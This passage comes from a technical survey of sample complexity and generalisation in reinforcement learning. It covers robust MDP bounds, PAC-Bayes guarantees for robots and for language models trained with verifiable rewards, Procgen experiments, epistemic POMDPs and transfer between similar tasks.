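*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the requirement of a worthless state with a limit on the ratio between how often the agent visits a state in the worst case and how often it visits that state in training. The supremal visitation ratio, C_vr, is the largest value of this ratio over all policies, steps and states. If a Working machine breaks with probability 0.05 in training and 0.15 in the worst case, the ratio is 3, and the agent will see enough breakdowns to find the right button.

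Neither assumption implies the other. The machine that breaks 5 percent of the time has a modest visitation ratio but no worthless state, while the original factory machine has a worthless state but an infinite ratio, because training never reaches Broken. He and colleagues explain that fail states help because, with a total variation set, the worst case never makes any state other than the fail state more likely to follow an action than it is in training. This isn't true of χ² and Kullback–Leibler sets, which can make rare next states much more common, so He and colleagues rely on the visitation ratio for those sets.

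They also study penalties in place of hard uncertainty sets. Nature may then choose any transition probabilities, but each change adds β times its size to the agent's total. A penalty can be easier to compute with, but it does not remove support shift. In the example with two buttons, under a total variation penalty with β = 0.5, nature gains by breaking the machine with certainty after step 1. The penalised value is 1.95 with the right button and 1.75 with the wrong one, a larger difference than with the hard set. With β above 1.5, nature gains nothing by changing the training environment, so the difficulty disappears, but the policy is no longer protected against such changes.

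For both hard sets and penalties, He and colleagues prove that regret must grow at least as fast as √(C_vr K) in some environments, and their algorithm matches this dependence on C_vr and K. In their hardest environments, the ratio C_vr is 2^(2A) for A actions, which is about a million with ten actions. They also ran the algorithm for a fixed number of episodes in a small environment where they could adjust the ratio, and the learned policy fell further short of the best policy as the ratio rose.

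For problems too large for a table, Ghosh, Atia and Wang use a class of candidate value functions in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025). Their bound depends on a robust version of the Bellman–Eluder dimension, and the class must satisfy completeness for the robust Bellman equation. They assume that every next state in the uncertainty set is also possible in training. Kullback–Leibler and χ² sets satisfy this automatically. For total variation sets, they add the assumption that the environment has fail states, which serves the same purpose as in Lu and colleagues' result.

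Their other bounds are harder to accept because they contain no visitation ratio, although He and colleagues' lower bound requires one for these kinds of set. The Kullback–Leibler bound also cannot be correct for small sets. It is proportional to ρ², so it falls to zero samples as the set shrinks, but the problem then becomes the ordinary one, which still requires samples.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the total variation version on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. When they changed the pole to lengths from a quarter to twice its training length, the robust agent stayed near the maximum score of 500, while the best ordinary method scored between about 330 and 480. CartPole suits the theory because an episode ends when the pole falls, and the agent can then earn no more reward.

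Some tasks also have a safety requirement that must hold in the worst case. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, require a second total, such as the number of acceptable parts a factory produces, to stay above a threshold. The best action can then depend on how much of that total the agent has already collected, so they add the amount still needed to the state. They avoid support shift by assuming a generative model, and call removing this assumption "highly nontrivial".

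Ganguly and Ghosh compare their policy only with policies that meet the threshold on every path nature can produce. A total variation set allows nature to move the system to any state after any action, so on the original factory machine, nature can cause a breakdown after the first step. If the threshold is higher than what that step alone contributes, no policy meets it on every path, and the comparison includes no policies.

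The table compares the bounds for total variation sets, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column uses S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ρ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and C_vr = 3, and counts each step of an episode as one sample.

| Result | What makes the necessary states learnable | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The worst state is worth nothing | min(H, 1/ρ)H³SA/ε² | 8 million |
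| He and colleagues | Training visits every state often enough | C_vr S³AH⁵/ε² | 120 billion |
| Ghosh and colleagues, applied to a table | Fail states | min(H, 1/ρ)²H⁵S²A²/ε² | 64 billion |
| Ganguly and Ghosh, with a constraint | A generative model | SAH⁵/ε² | 400 million |

The visitation ratio, C_vr, can change He and colleagues' figure enormously. If a Working machine breaks with probability 2^(−30) in training and about 0.1 in the worst case, C_vr is at least 100 million instead of 3.

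## What can be promised about new environments drawn from the training distribution?

A robust policy is designed for the worst environment in a set. But someone who owns hundreds of machines may only want to know how well a policy trained on some of them will do, on average, on the rest. If the training machines and the new ones are random draws from the same source, this resembles estimating the opinions of all voters from a sample.

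### Each environment is one sample

Suppose someone draws N training environments independently from a distribution over environments. In each one, a policy gets a score, which is its total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score in training differs from its true average over the whole distribution by more than t. That chance is at most

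2e^(−2Nt²).

A learner, however, picks its policy after seeing the scores, and the policy with the best scores may only have been lucky. A union bound covers this case. If there are M candidate policies, the chance that any of them is off by more than t is at most M times as large. Setting 2Me^(−2Nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √( [ln M + ln(2/δ)] / (2N) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the training average of every candidate, including the one the learner picks, is then within t of its true average.

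Suppose the gauge on the metal-cutting machine has 100 possible readings and a policy assigns Fast or Careful to each, so there are 2^100 possible policies. With δ = 0.05, t is about 0.19 for 1,000 training machines and 0.06 for 10,000. For a single policy fixed in advance, t would be about 0.04 with 1,000 machines.

The policy with the highest training average is also at most 2t below the best candidate. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, and the horizon matters only through the rescaling of the score. The environments can be arbitrarily complex, provided they are drawn independently and the new environment comes from the same distribution.

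The guarantee covers only the average score, so a policy that averages 0.9 may do perfectly on nine machines and fail completely on the tenth. The guarantee is also relative to the best single policy for all the machines, not the best policy for each one. Finding a good shared policy can take exponentially many samples, which the formula doesn't account for.

### More steps in the same environments

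N is the number of environments, not steps. Suppose that on Fast, half of the factory's machines never break and the other half break with probability 0.1 per step. The agent can't tell the two kinds apart in advance. With γ = 0.9, always choosing Fast is worth 10 on the first kind and 5.26 on the second, an average of 7.63. Always choosing Careful is better on average because it is worth 8 on both kinds.

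An agent that trains on ten machines may get six or more of the sturdy kind. Fast then looks better, and the agent chooses wrongly. This happens 38 percent of the time, even if the agent runs each machine long enough to know both values exactly. The chance of a wrong choice falls to 7 percent with 100 machines and to less than one in a million with 1,000. With extra steps on the same ten machines, the agent learns more about those ten but nothing about how common each kind is.

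### Replacing the count with a distance

Counting policies works badly for neural networks. A network with 500,000 weights of 16 bits each is one of 2^8,000,000 possible networks, so the formula requires about 1.1 billion training environments for a margin of 0.05.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced for supervised learning in the late 1990s, replace the count with a distance. Before seeing any data, the designer chooses a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies. After training, the learner outputs another distribution P, called the posterior, and draws its policy from that. If the cost of a policy in each environment lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P at once,

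true average cost ≤ training cost + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior. The prior doesn't have to be accurate. A poor one leaves the bound valid but makes it looser.

Suppose the prior for the metal-cutting machine chooses Fast or Careful by a coin toss at each of the 100 readings. A learner that fixes all 100 choices has a divergence of 100 ln 2, equal to ln M in the earlier formula. A learner that fixes only the ten choices that matter and leaves the other 90 to the coin has a divergence of 10 ln 2. With 1,000 machines and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.20 for the first learner and 0.08 for the second. For a network whose prior and posterior are bell curves of the same width centred on two sets of weights, the divergence depends on how far training moved the weights, not on how many there are.

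*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies these bounds to robots that, unlike PAC-MDP agents, must do well as soon as they enter a new environment.

In one experiment, a simulated ground vehicle with a depth sensor had to drive among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The learner chose a distribution over 50 steering rules, and the loss was 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Majumdar and colleagues then estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 new environments.

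| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate (99 percent confidence) | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

These guarantees use a form of the bound that is tighter when costs are low. If a policy has no failures in 1,000 training environments and a divergence of 3, then with δ = 0.05 the square-root formula limits the failure rate in new environments to 7 percent, while the tighter form limits it to 1 percent.

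A neural network that chose how a robot arm should grasp an object had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6 percent after training on 2,000 objects. For a small drone trained in 1,000 simulated environments, the guarantee was 88.6 percent, and the real drone got through 18 of 20 new obstacle courses. Twenty flights are too few to test the guarantee closely, and it covers only courses like the simulated ones.

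Majumdar and colleagues also allow the new environments to come from a different distribution, as long as its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution is below a known limit. In their example, the obstacles' radius increased by 11 centimeters on average. With 10,000 training environments, the guaranteed upper bound on the collision rate rose from 6.6 to 18.5 percent, while the measured rate rose from about 5.6 to 8.0 percent. More data would hardly lower the bound for a shift of this size, which would still be about 17 percent with unlimited training environments. The guarantee also excludes any kind of environment that has zero probability in training, just as Kullback–Leibler uncertainty sets exclude next states that have zero probability under the nominal model.

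### A guarantee for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to teach language models to solve problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code with tests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first informative PAC-Bayes bounds for this method for models with billions of parameters.

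Here each prompt counts as one environment. Let m be the number of training prompts, drawn independently, and n the number of answers the model generates for each. Let C be the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible change at once,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √( [C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)] / (2m) ).

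The proof again combines Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound, but it divides δ unequally. A change that takes C bits to describe gets a share of roughly 2^(−C), so simple changes get most of δ and a small margin. Picking one of 2^100 policies takes 100 bits, and 100 ln 2 is the ln M of the earlier formula. (The term 2 ln C pays for marking where the description ends.)

Random answers complicate the proof. A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Zhu and colleagues use a standard technique, the Gumbel-max trick, to draw all the random numbers first, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model. This lets them separately bound the error from having only m prompts and the error from having only n answers to each. Generating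 more answers can make the second error as small as one likes, but reducing the first takes more prompts, just as the factory's agent needed more machines.

The formula is useless unless C is small. A change that took 16 bits for each of 4 billion parameters would give a margin of about 250 for the mathematics data below, and accuracy can't exceed 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore compress the change:

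1. Train a teacher model with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its size doesn't matter, because the bound depends only on the final model.
2. Train a student from the same base model to imitate the teacher. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher provides a signal for every token.
3. Allow the student only 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in all. A fixed formula, set in advance, turns them into changes to the weights.
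4. Round these numbers to five levels and encode the result.

The final description takes less than a kilobyte, and the students keep 84 to 97 percent of their teachers' accuracy. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the few adjustable numbers, without imitation, lowers the guarantee by 15 percent on average.

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts, with 64 answers each. Measuring accuracy this way adds 2.2 percentage points to the margin. The table gives the full margins from their formula at 95 percent confidence.

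| Domain | Training prompts | Description of the change (bits) | Guarantee lies below measured accuracy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

In all four domains, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51 points. The students must therefore have learned something that carries over to new prompts of the same kind, rather than just memorizing answers.

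Someone who only wants a certificate can use a simpler method. If the model is fixed before anyone looks at a fresh set of test prompts, no union bound is needed and C drops out. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 answers each, the margin is then 2.4 points for a model of any size, including the uncompressed teacher. Zhu and colleagues use this version to test each student on the other three domains. All twelve guarantees were informative, and nine were above the base model's accuracy. The compression bound can instead show, from the training prompts alone, that learning has generalised.

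The margin also depends on what counts as an independent sample. The 2.5 million SQL prompts cover 16,583 databases, with about 150 prompts for each. For new questions about the same databases, 2.5 million may be a fair count. For questions about new databases, the independent samples are the databases, and the same formula gives a margin of more than 40 points. The proof also requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts, so it would not cover the result if the model's developers had already trained it on some of these public questions.

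The theorem extends to tasks in which the model takes several turns, such as querying a database before answering, provided the environment's responses are either deterministic or a fixed function of random noise. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools. If the distribution of prompts changes, their guarantee no longer holds without labelled data from the new conditions.

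### Certifying one environment

A PAC-Bayes bound for reinforcement learning doesn't always concern new environments. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, take T trajectories from a single environment and bound a policy's value on further trajectories from that environment. Steps within a trajectory depend on one another, so their margin includes the mixing time τ. For rewards up to 1 and long trajectories, it is

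√( τ [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)] / (T(1 − γ²)) ).

With γ = 0.9, τ = 10, a divergence of 10, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 trajectories, the margin is 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 10. The margin shrinks to zero as T grows, but even then a certificate for one factory machine does not guarantee anything about another machine.

Their algorithm computes this bound during training and uses it to guide exploration. In four simulated tasks in which a robot learns to run or hop, the certified value rose as the policy improved. But the certificates depend on an estimate of the mixing time, and Zitouni and colleagues warn that underestimating it makes the certificates overconfident, so they take the largest of several estimates.

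### How many levels did agents need?

Most of the experimental evidence to compare with these bounds comes from video games whose levels are generated by a program. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin that is always at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin gives a reward. Researchers can train an agent on N levels and test it on new ones from the same generator.

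The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with the better of two standard network designs.

| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The agent trained on 100 levels therefore had over 2.5 million steps on each, and still failed on a third of new levels. In a maze game from the same paper, the gap was nearly 12 points with 16,000 levels and closed only at about 128,000 levels.

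These numbers were surprisingly large in 2018, when researchers often trained and tested agents on the same levels, but they are far smaller than the theory requires. The gap in CoinRun fell below 5 points by 4,000 levels, while a bound based on counting the possible networks with 500,000 weights would require 1.1 billion levels. The gap also shrank faster than the formula's 1/√N rate. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 levels should halve the gap, but it fell from 12.9 points to 1.8.

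Bounds that count policies also get the effect of network size wrong. A larger network has more candidate policies and therefore a larger margin, yet Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks did better on new levels. PAC-Bayes bounds fit these experiments more easily because a large network can stay close to its prior. A penalty on large weights, one of the methods that reduced overfitting in CoinRun, resembles a prior centered on zero.

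A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to the 16 games of Procgen. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. Running such experiments regularly would have taken too much computation, so they recommended training on 500 levels, or 200 in the easy version. They chose 500 because generalisation begins to appear at about that size, though closing the gap can take many more.

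In another experiment, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, as in many older games. They became competent on the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

### What recent experiments add

The 200-level test is still in use, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). The required number of levels depends on the game, the network and the learning method, so the 2019 figure of 10,000 doesn't apply in every case. But recent work confirms that extra training steps are a poor substitute for extra levels.

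Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with a player that presses buttons at random. In Heist, a game of mazes with locked doors, agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps scored 2.9 on new levels, while random play scored 3.2. After 25 million steps, their score on the training levels was 6.9, almost twice that of random play, but their score on new levels did not change. The agents did no better than random play on new levels at either point, so they had no generalisation to lose, and the gap widened only because their score on the training levels rose.

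Keshari also found that the way an agent picks its actions can reverse a result. In Miner, agents that drew actions at random from their learned probabilities scored 5.9 on new levels, about five times as much as random play. When the same agents always took their most probable action, they scored 0.6, half as much as random play. A bound for a randomised policy likewise does not carry over to a deterministic version of it. Keshari tested only eight games, with six runs of each at 8 million steps, so the scores are not the best these methods can reach.

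Changing what an agent learns from can also help it generalise from few levels. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues trained agents to imitate people who played 200 levels of Maze and Heist. Some players saw the whole level, while others saw only their character's immediate surroundings and had to explore. The agents all saw the whole level, but those that imitated the "blindfolded" players did significantly better on new levels.

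This follows from their theorem, in which one part of the error shrinks with the number of demonstrations per level and another shrinks only with the number of levels m, in proportion to √(I/m). I is the amount of information about the particular level that the player's behavior depends on, so halving I reduces this part as much as doubling m. The player must still be able to solve the levels without the hidden information, or the agent will copy the player's failures.

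For language models, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments that generate problems, such as sorting lists or solving Sudoku, and set 50 aside at random for testing. Each environment can produce unlimited problems, which get harder as the model improves. Training on more environments, up to 256, consistently improved results on the 50 test environments. The test set had 2,500 problems but only 50 environments, and if those are independent, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 19 points in a model's average score. Comparisons between models on the same 50 are likely to be more accurate.

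In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), language models learned to search for facts in a single fictional world, and did about as well in two newly generated worlds, one the same size and one ten times larger, that shared none of its facts. The bounds guarantee nothing when N = 1, because they have to allow for worlds that differ in ways that matter. These worlds seem to differ mainly in their facts, which a searching agent can look up, and that would explain why training in one was enough. The factory's agent would also need only one machine if all the machines were alike, but it can't learn from one machine that they are.

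## When does training on similar environments fail to transfer?

Small differences between environments can also be much harder to handle than a new set of facts. Malik and colleagues study families of environments that share their states and actions and look nearly the same at every step. The goal is to find one policy with a high average value over the family. By the simulation lemma, this is easy if the rewards and transition probabilities differ by much less than 1/H. If they differ by an amount of order 1/H, the number of samples needed can be exponential in H.

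This holds even under a condition that Malik and colleagues call weak proximity, which requires the environments to be similar step by step and to share a single policy that is optimal or nearly optimal from each environment's starting state. They also make the agent's task easier by assuming that a known algorithm can solve each environment on its own with a modest number of samples, that the agent can draw any number of environments without using up samples, and that it has a generative model of each one.

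### A recipe that works everywhere

Malik and colleagues prove the result with a binary tree, which one can picture as a chain of factories. In each factory, the agent makes a product by pressing one of two buttons 100 times. The first 50 presses select a recipe and the last 50 enter a code. Each factory has its own code, which works with every recipe except a master recipe, whose code is the same in every factory. A recipe with the right code earns a total reward of 1.

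The agent earns nothing for the first part of a code, then about 0.034 for each correct press until the total reaches 1. The rewards in two factories therefore differ by at most 0.034 on any step, and the transitions are identical.

A single factory is easy to solve. The agent picks any recipe and tries the possible openings, about 2 million in this example, until it finds the one that leads to a reward. It then learns from the rewards which button to press. But it has almost certainly learned an ordinary recipe with a local code, which earns at most 0.02 on average over all the factories.

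The master recipe is one of 2^49, or about 563 trillion. All the others behave identically within a factory, so testing them doesn't help narrow the search, and the agent has to try recipes one by one. Malik and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs exponentially many queries to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average value is within 1/4 of the best.

The agent can have enough training factories and still fail to find the master recipe. A policy here amounts to a sequence of 100 presses, so there are 2^100 policies. By the formula for environments drawn from a distribution, about 3,650 factories are enough to estimate the average value of every policy to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence. The master recipe would stand out clearly in such a sample, but the agent would still have to find it among the 2^100 policies.

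Small differences in transitions cause the same problem. In another version of the construction, all the environments have the same rewards, but an agent on a wrong path has a 10/H chance of dropping into a worthless state at each of the last H/2 steps. With H = 100, such an agent reaches the end only 0.5 percent of the time. Malik and colleagues also show that a trained agent can solve a new environment faster than an untrained one only if it has already made exponentially many queries to narrow down where the shared path is.

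### A policy that is good from every state

The master recipe is optimal for an agent that starts with it, but an agent that has already selected an ordinary recipe needs the local code, which differs between factories. Malik and colleagues rule out such cases with a stronger condition called strong proximity, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state of every environment.

Their algorithm, GenRL, then builds a shared policy one step at a time:

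1. Draw n environments from the distribution.
2. In each one, repeat the actions chosen so far and then try every possible next action.
3. For each action, add its reward to an estimate of the best value that any policy could get from the next state in that environment.
4. Average these totals over the n environments, keep the action with the highest average and move on to the next step.

The estimates in step 3 come from solving each environment separately, so they may be based on a different continuation in each. This is harmless under strong proximity, because one continuation is nearly optimal in all the environments. In the chain of factories, every recipe has, in each factory, some code that earns 1, so all the averages are equal and GenRL selects a recipe arbitrarily.

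Suppose the shared policy is within η of optimal from every state, and the estimates of the best values are accurate to within ξ. With

n = (H²/ε²) ln(2HA/δ)

environments at each step, GenRL's average value falls short of the best by at most ε + 3ηH + 3ξH, with probability at least 1 − δ. For H = 10, two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 67,000 environments per step. The other two terms grow with the horizon. If H = 100, a shared policy that is only 0.001 below optimal already adds 0.3 to the bound, when the largest possible total reward is 1.

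The rewards may differ by any amount as long as the shared policy exists, but the transitions must be deterministic and the same in every environment. The theorem can therefore cover some changes in what customers pay for, but not a move to the hotter hall. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting and suggest that the exact condition for efficient transfer lies between weak and strong proximity.

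### Not knowing which environment this is

An agent can also solve all its training environments perfectly and still learn the wrong kind of policy for a new one. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. Each zoo provides a hand-drawn map of where the otters live. The robot can follow the map or look through the enclosure windows, which lets it find the otters 95 percent of the time. With practice it reads all the training maps perfectly, so following the map is optimal in training. But if it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better.

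The map always contains everything the robot needs, but many ways of reading maps fit the training zoos and give different answers for a new one. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over environments, starting with a prior and updating it with the training data. They then imagine that each test episode draws an environment at random from this distribution without telling the agent which one it got. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. They call it the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part reflects what the agent doesn't know about the environment. If the prior is right, a policy's value in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected value at test time.

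An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, and standard algorithms look for one. In a POMDP the best policy usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to randomise.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must say which of ten kinds it is. A wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent then guesses again on the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with deep Q-learning, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate action values. On a new picture, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended.

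Suppose the agent assigns an 80 percent probability to a picture showing a coat and a 20 percent probability to it showing a pullover. The table compares four ways of guessing.

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always say "coat" | 4 |
| Say "coat" 80 percent of the time, at random | 1 |
| Say "coat" two thirds of the time, at random | 0.8 |
| Say "coat" first, then "pullover" | 0.2 |

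The last policy, process of elimination, is the best possible, but it requires the agent to remember its first guess. The third is the best policy without memory. An agent that gives the right answer with probability π on each try makes 1/π − 1 wrong guesses on average. To minimise the expected number of wrong guesses, a memoryless agent should choose each answer with probability proportional to the square root of its confidence in that answer. Since √0.8 is twice √0.2, it should choose the more likely answer twice as often as the other.

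With only one guess, as in ordinary classification, the agent should name the most likely kind. Repeated guesses change the best strategy, but the agent can't learn this from its training rewards. It knows the right answer for every training picture, so a policy that would switch after a mistake gets the same training reward as one that wouldn't.

The losses can be much larger than in this game. Suppose Fast earns 1 per step on 99 percent of machines and loses 199 per step on the rest, while switching a machine off earns 0. Always choosing Fast is optimal on 99 percent of machines, but it loses an average of 1 per step across all machines. An agent that chooses between Fast and off by tossing a coin loses half as much on average.

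The best policy may use actions that are not optimal in any environment. Suppose half the machines earn 1 on a red setting and lose 2 on a blue one, and the other half do the reverse. An agent without memory should leave the machine off, although that is never the best choice for an agent that knows which kind it has. An agent with memory can try red once to learn which kind it has. That first step loses 0.5 on average, and the agent then earns 1 per step, so with γ = 0.9 the policy is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5.

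### Varying the actions in Procgen

The full epistemic POMDP is too hard to compute for video games, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an algorithm called LEEP. LEEP trains four policies on different random resamples of the training levels and penalises each for moving away from a combined policy. The combined policy gives an action a high probability if any of the four does, so it varies its actions where the four disagree.

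LEEP was tested in 2021 on four Procgen games in which agents had done much worse on new levels than on the 200 training levels. It clearly beat PPO, a standard algorithm, on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. However, the four policies that LEEP combines only crudely approximate everything the agent might be uncertain about. The combined policy also has no memory, so it cannot try options and rule out those that fail.

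Randomness at test time has since proved common in Procgen research, often without anyone deciding on it. Keshari audited twelve Procgen codebases in 2026. Eleven of them test agents on new levels, and when an agent learns action probabilities directly, all eleven sample its actions from those probabilities. In nine of them, the evaluation code doesn't set this explicitly. Sampling greatly improved scores in Miner, but in Fruitbot agents scored 22.9 with sampling and 25.8 when they always took their most probable action. This fits a warning by Ghosh and colleagues that general-purpose randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on what the agent is unsure about.

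Other methods respond to that uncertainty more directly. Keshari notes that Zisselman and colleagues improved Procgen results in 2023 by having the agent explore during the test. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) measures a policy's uncertainty by running its network several times with random parts switched off, and has a small language model plan when that uncertainty is high.

### What pre-training can and cannot do

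In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) study how much earlier training in other environments helps an agent in a new one, both when it can learn by exploring there and when it cannot.

When the best action differs between environments and the agent can't tell which one it is in, no amount of training guarantees a policy close to the best one for each new environment. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments, each with a single choice among ten buttons. In each environment, a different button gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Even with complete knowledge of this distribution, every policy earns 0.1 on average, 0.9 less than an agent that knew its environment.

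The agent can still aim for the single policy with the highest average value across environments. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within ε of that average. The number of environments it needs grows with 1/ε² and with the logarithm of the effective number of policies, the same rate as in supervised learning. The number of episodes in each environment grows with S²AH²/ε². The tree in Malik and colleagues has about 2^H states, so there this number is exponential in H, which is consistent with their result. The algorithm must also find the policy with the highest average estimated value, and the bound doesn't include that computation.

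If the agent can keep learning in the new environment for K episodes, pre-training helps less as K grows. Ye and colleagues prove that, for some families of environments, even an agent that knows the exact distribution of environments cannot reduce its regret by more than a factor of 16 once K is large enough. They suspect the true factor could be close to 1. The benefit shrinks because pre-training provides a fixed amount of information, while the amount the agent needs to keep reducing its shortfall grows with K.

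Pre-training can help a great deal over a limited number of episodes. Ye and colleagues' algorithm, PCE, first collects a small set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every environment, and records the value each policy should achieve. In the new environment, it runs the policy with the highest recorded value. If the actual rewards differ from that value by more than chance would explain, PCE drops the policy and tries the next.

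PCE's regret is about √(CK), where C is the smallest number of environments that together account for nearly all of the probability. If a factory has only two kinds of machine, C is at most 2. With K = 10,000 and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the regret is then about 141, leaving out constants and logarithms. Learning from scratch would give about 2,000 for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10. The preparation takes a lot of computation, because PCE has to solve about 20,000 sampled environments and test each resulting policy on all of them, or about 400 million tests in total.

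Ye and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on √(CK) in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. However, C counts environments, not policies. In the chain of factories, C is close to 2^49 even though one policy would work in every environment. The bound gives no guarantee until K exceeds C.

Ye and colleagues conclude that when large losses are unacceptable and the agent cannot learn after deployment, training in an environment close to the real one is better than training in many different ones and hoping that the policy generalises.

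### How close is the nearest training task?

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that depends on this closeness:

shortfall in a new task ≤ ε_train + 2L × distance to the nearest training task.

Here ε_train is the policy's largest shortfall on any training task, and L is a smoothness constant. Any policy's value differs between two tasks by at most L times the distance between them. The bound holds even if the new task doesn't come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The distance term is doubled because changing every policy's value by up to B can add up to 2B to the shortfall, and here B is L times the distance.

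One distance that Hidaoui and colleagues suggest combines the largest differences in rewards and transitions. For rewards up to 1, it is the largest value, over all states and actions, of the reward difference plus γ/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the transition probabilities. We can then set L to 1/(1 − γ), and the smoothness assumption becomes the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.9, the second term for the move to the hot hall is again 18, far more than the actual shortfall.

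To keep that term below 1, the agent needs a training machine whose breakdown rate is within about 0.0056 of the new machine's. Nine evenly spaced machines cover the range from 0 to 0.1 if only Fast's breakdown rate varies. If ten transition probabilities vary independently over the same range, the same spacing requires 9^10 machines, about 3.5 billion.

More training tasks can also make ε_train larger, because one policy has to do well on all of them. An agent that trains in both halls but cannot tell them apart may settle on Careful, whose value in the cooler hall is 2 below the best. Hidaoui and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in a simulated warehouse where teams of robots fetch goods. As they added training tasks, scores on the training tasks fell and scores on new tasks rose. Across four kinds of simulated teamwork, training on several tasks instead of one improved results on new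 tasks by an average factor of 3.2. In the warehouse, recording more steps of the same tasks helped mainly on those tasks.

The researchers could not compute the theorem's distance in these experiments, so they used simple measures, such as the numbers of robots and shelves. Such measures can mislead. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* that transfer can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. A policy of always choosing Fast loses 4.74 in value when it moves to the hot hall, while the Careful policy that an agent would learn in the hot hall loses nothing when it moves the other way.

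Cho and colleagues therefore measure how much value given policies lose in each new task, and ask how many training tasks are needed to keep that loss below a chosen limit in every task. As in the exact version of the simulation lemma, changes in states that the policies never visit don't affect the loss. But a policy that loses little value can still be a poor one for the new task. By their measure, training in the hot hall covers both halls perfectly, although Careful's value in the cooler hall is 2 below the best.

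If the environment changes smoothly, an agent can use derivatives that describe how it responds to small changes. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) does this, so the model's error grows only with the square of the distance from the training context. Not all simulators can supply these derivatives.

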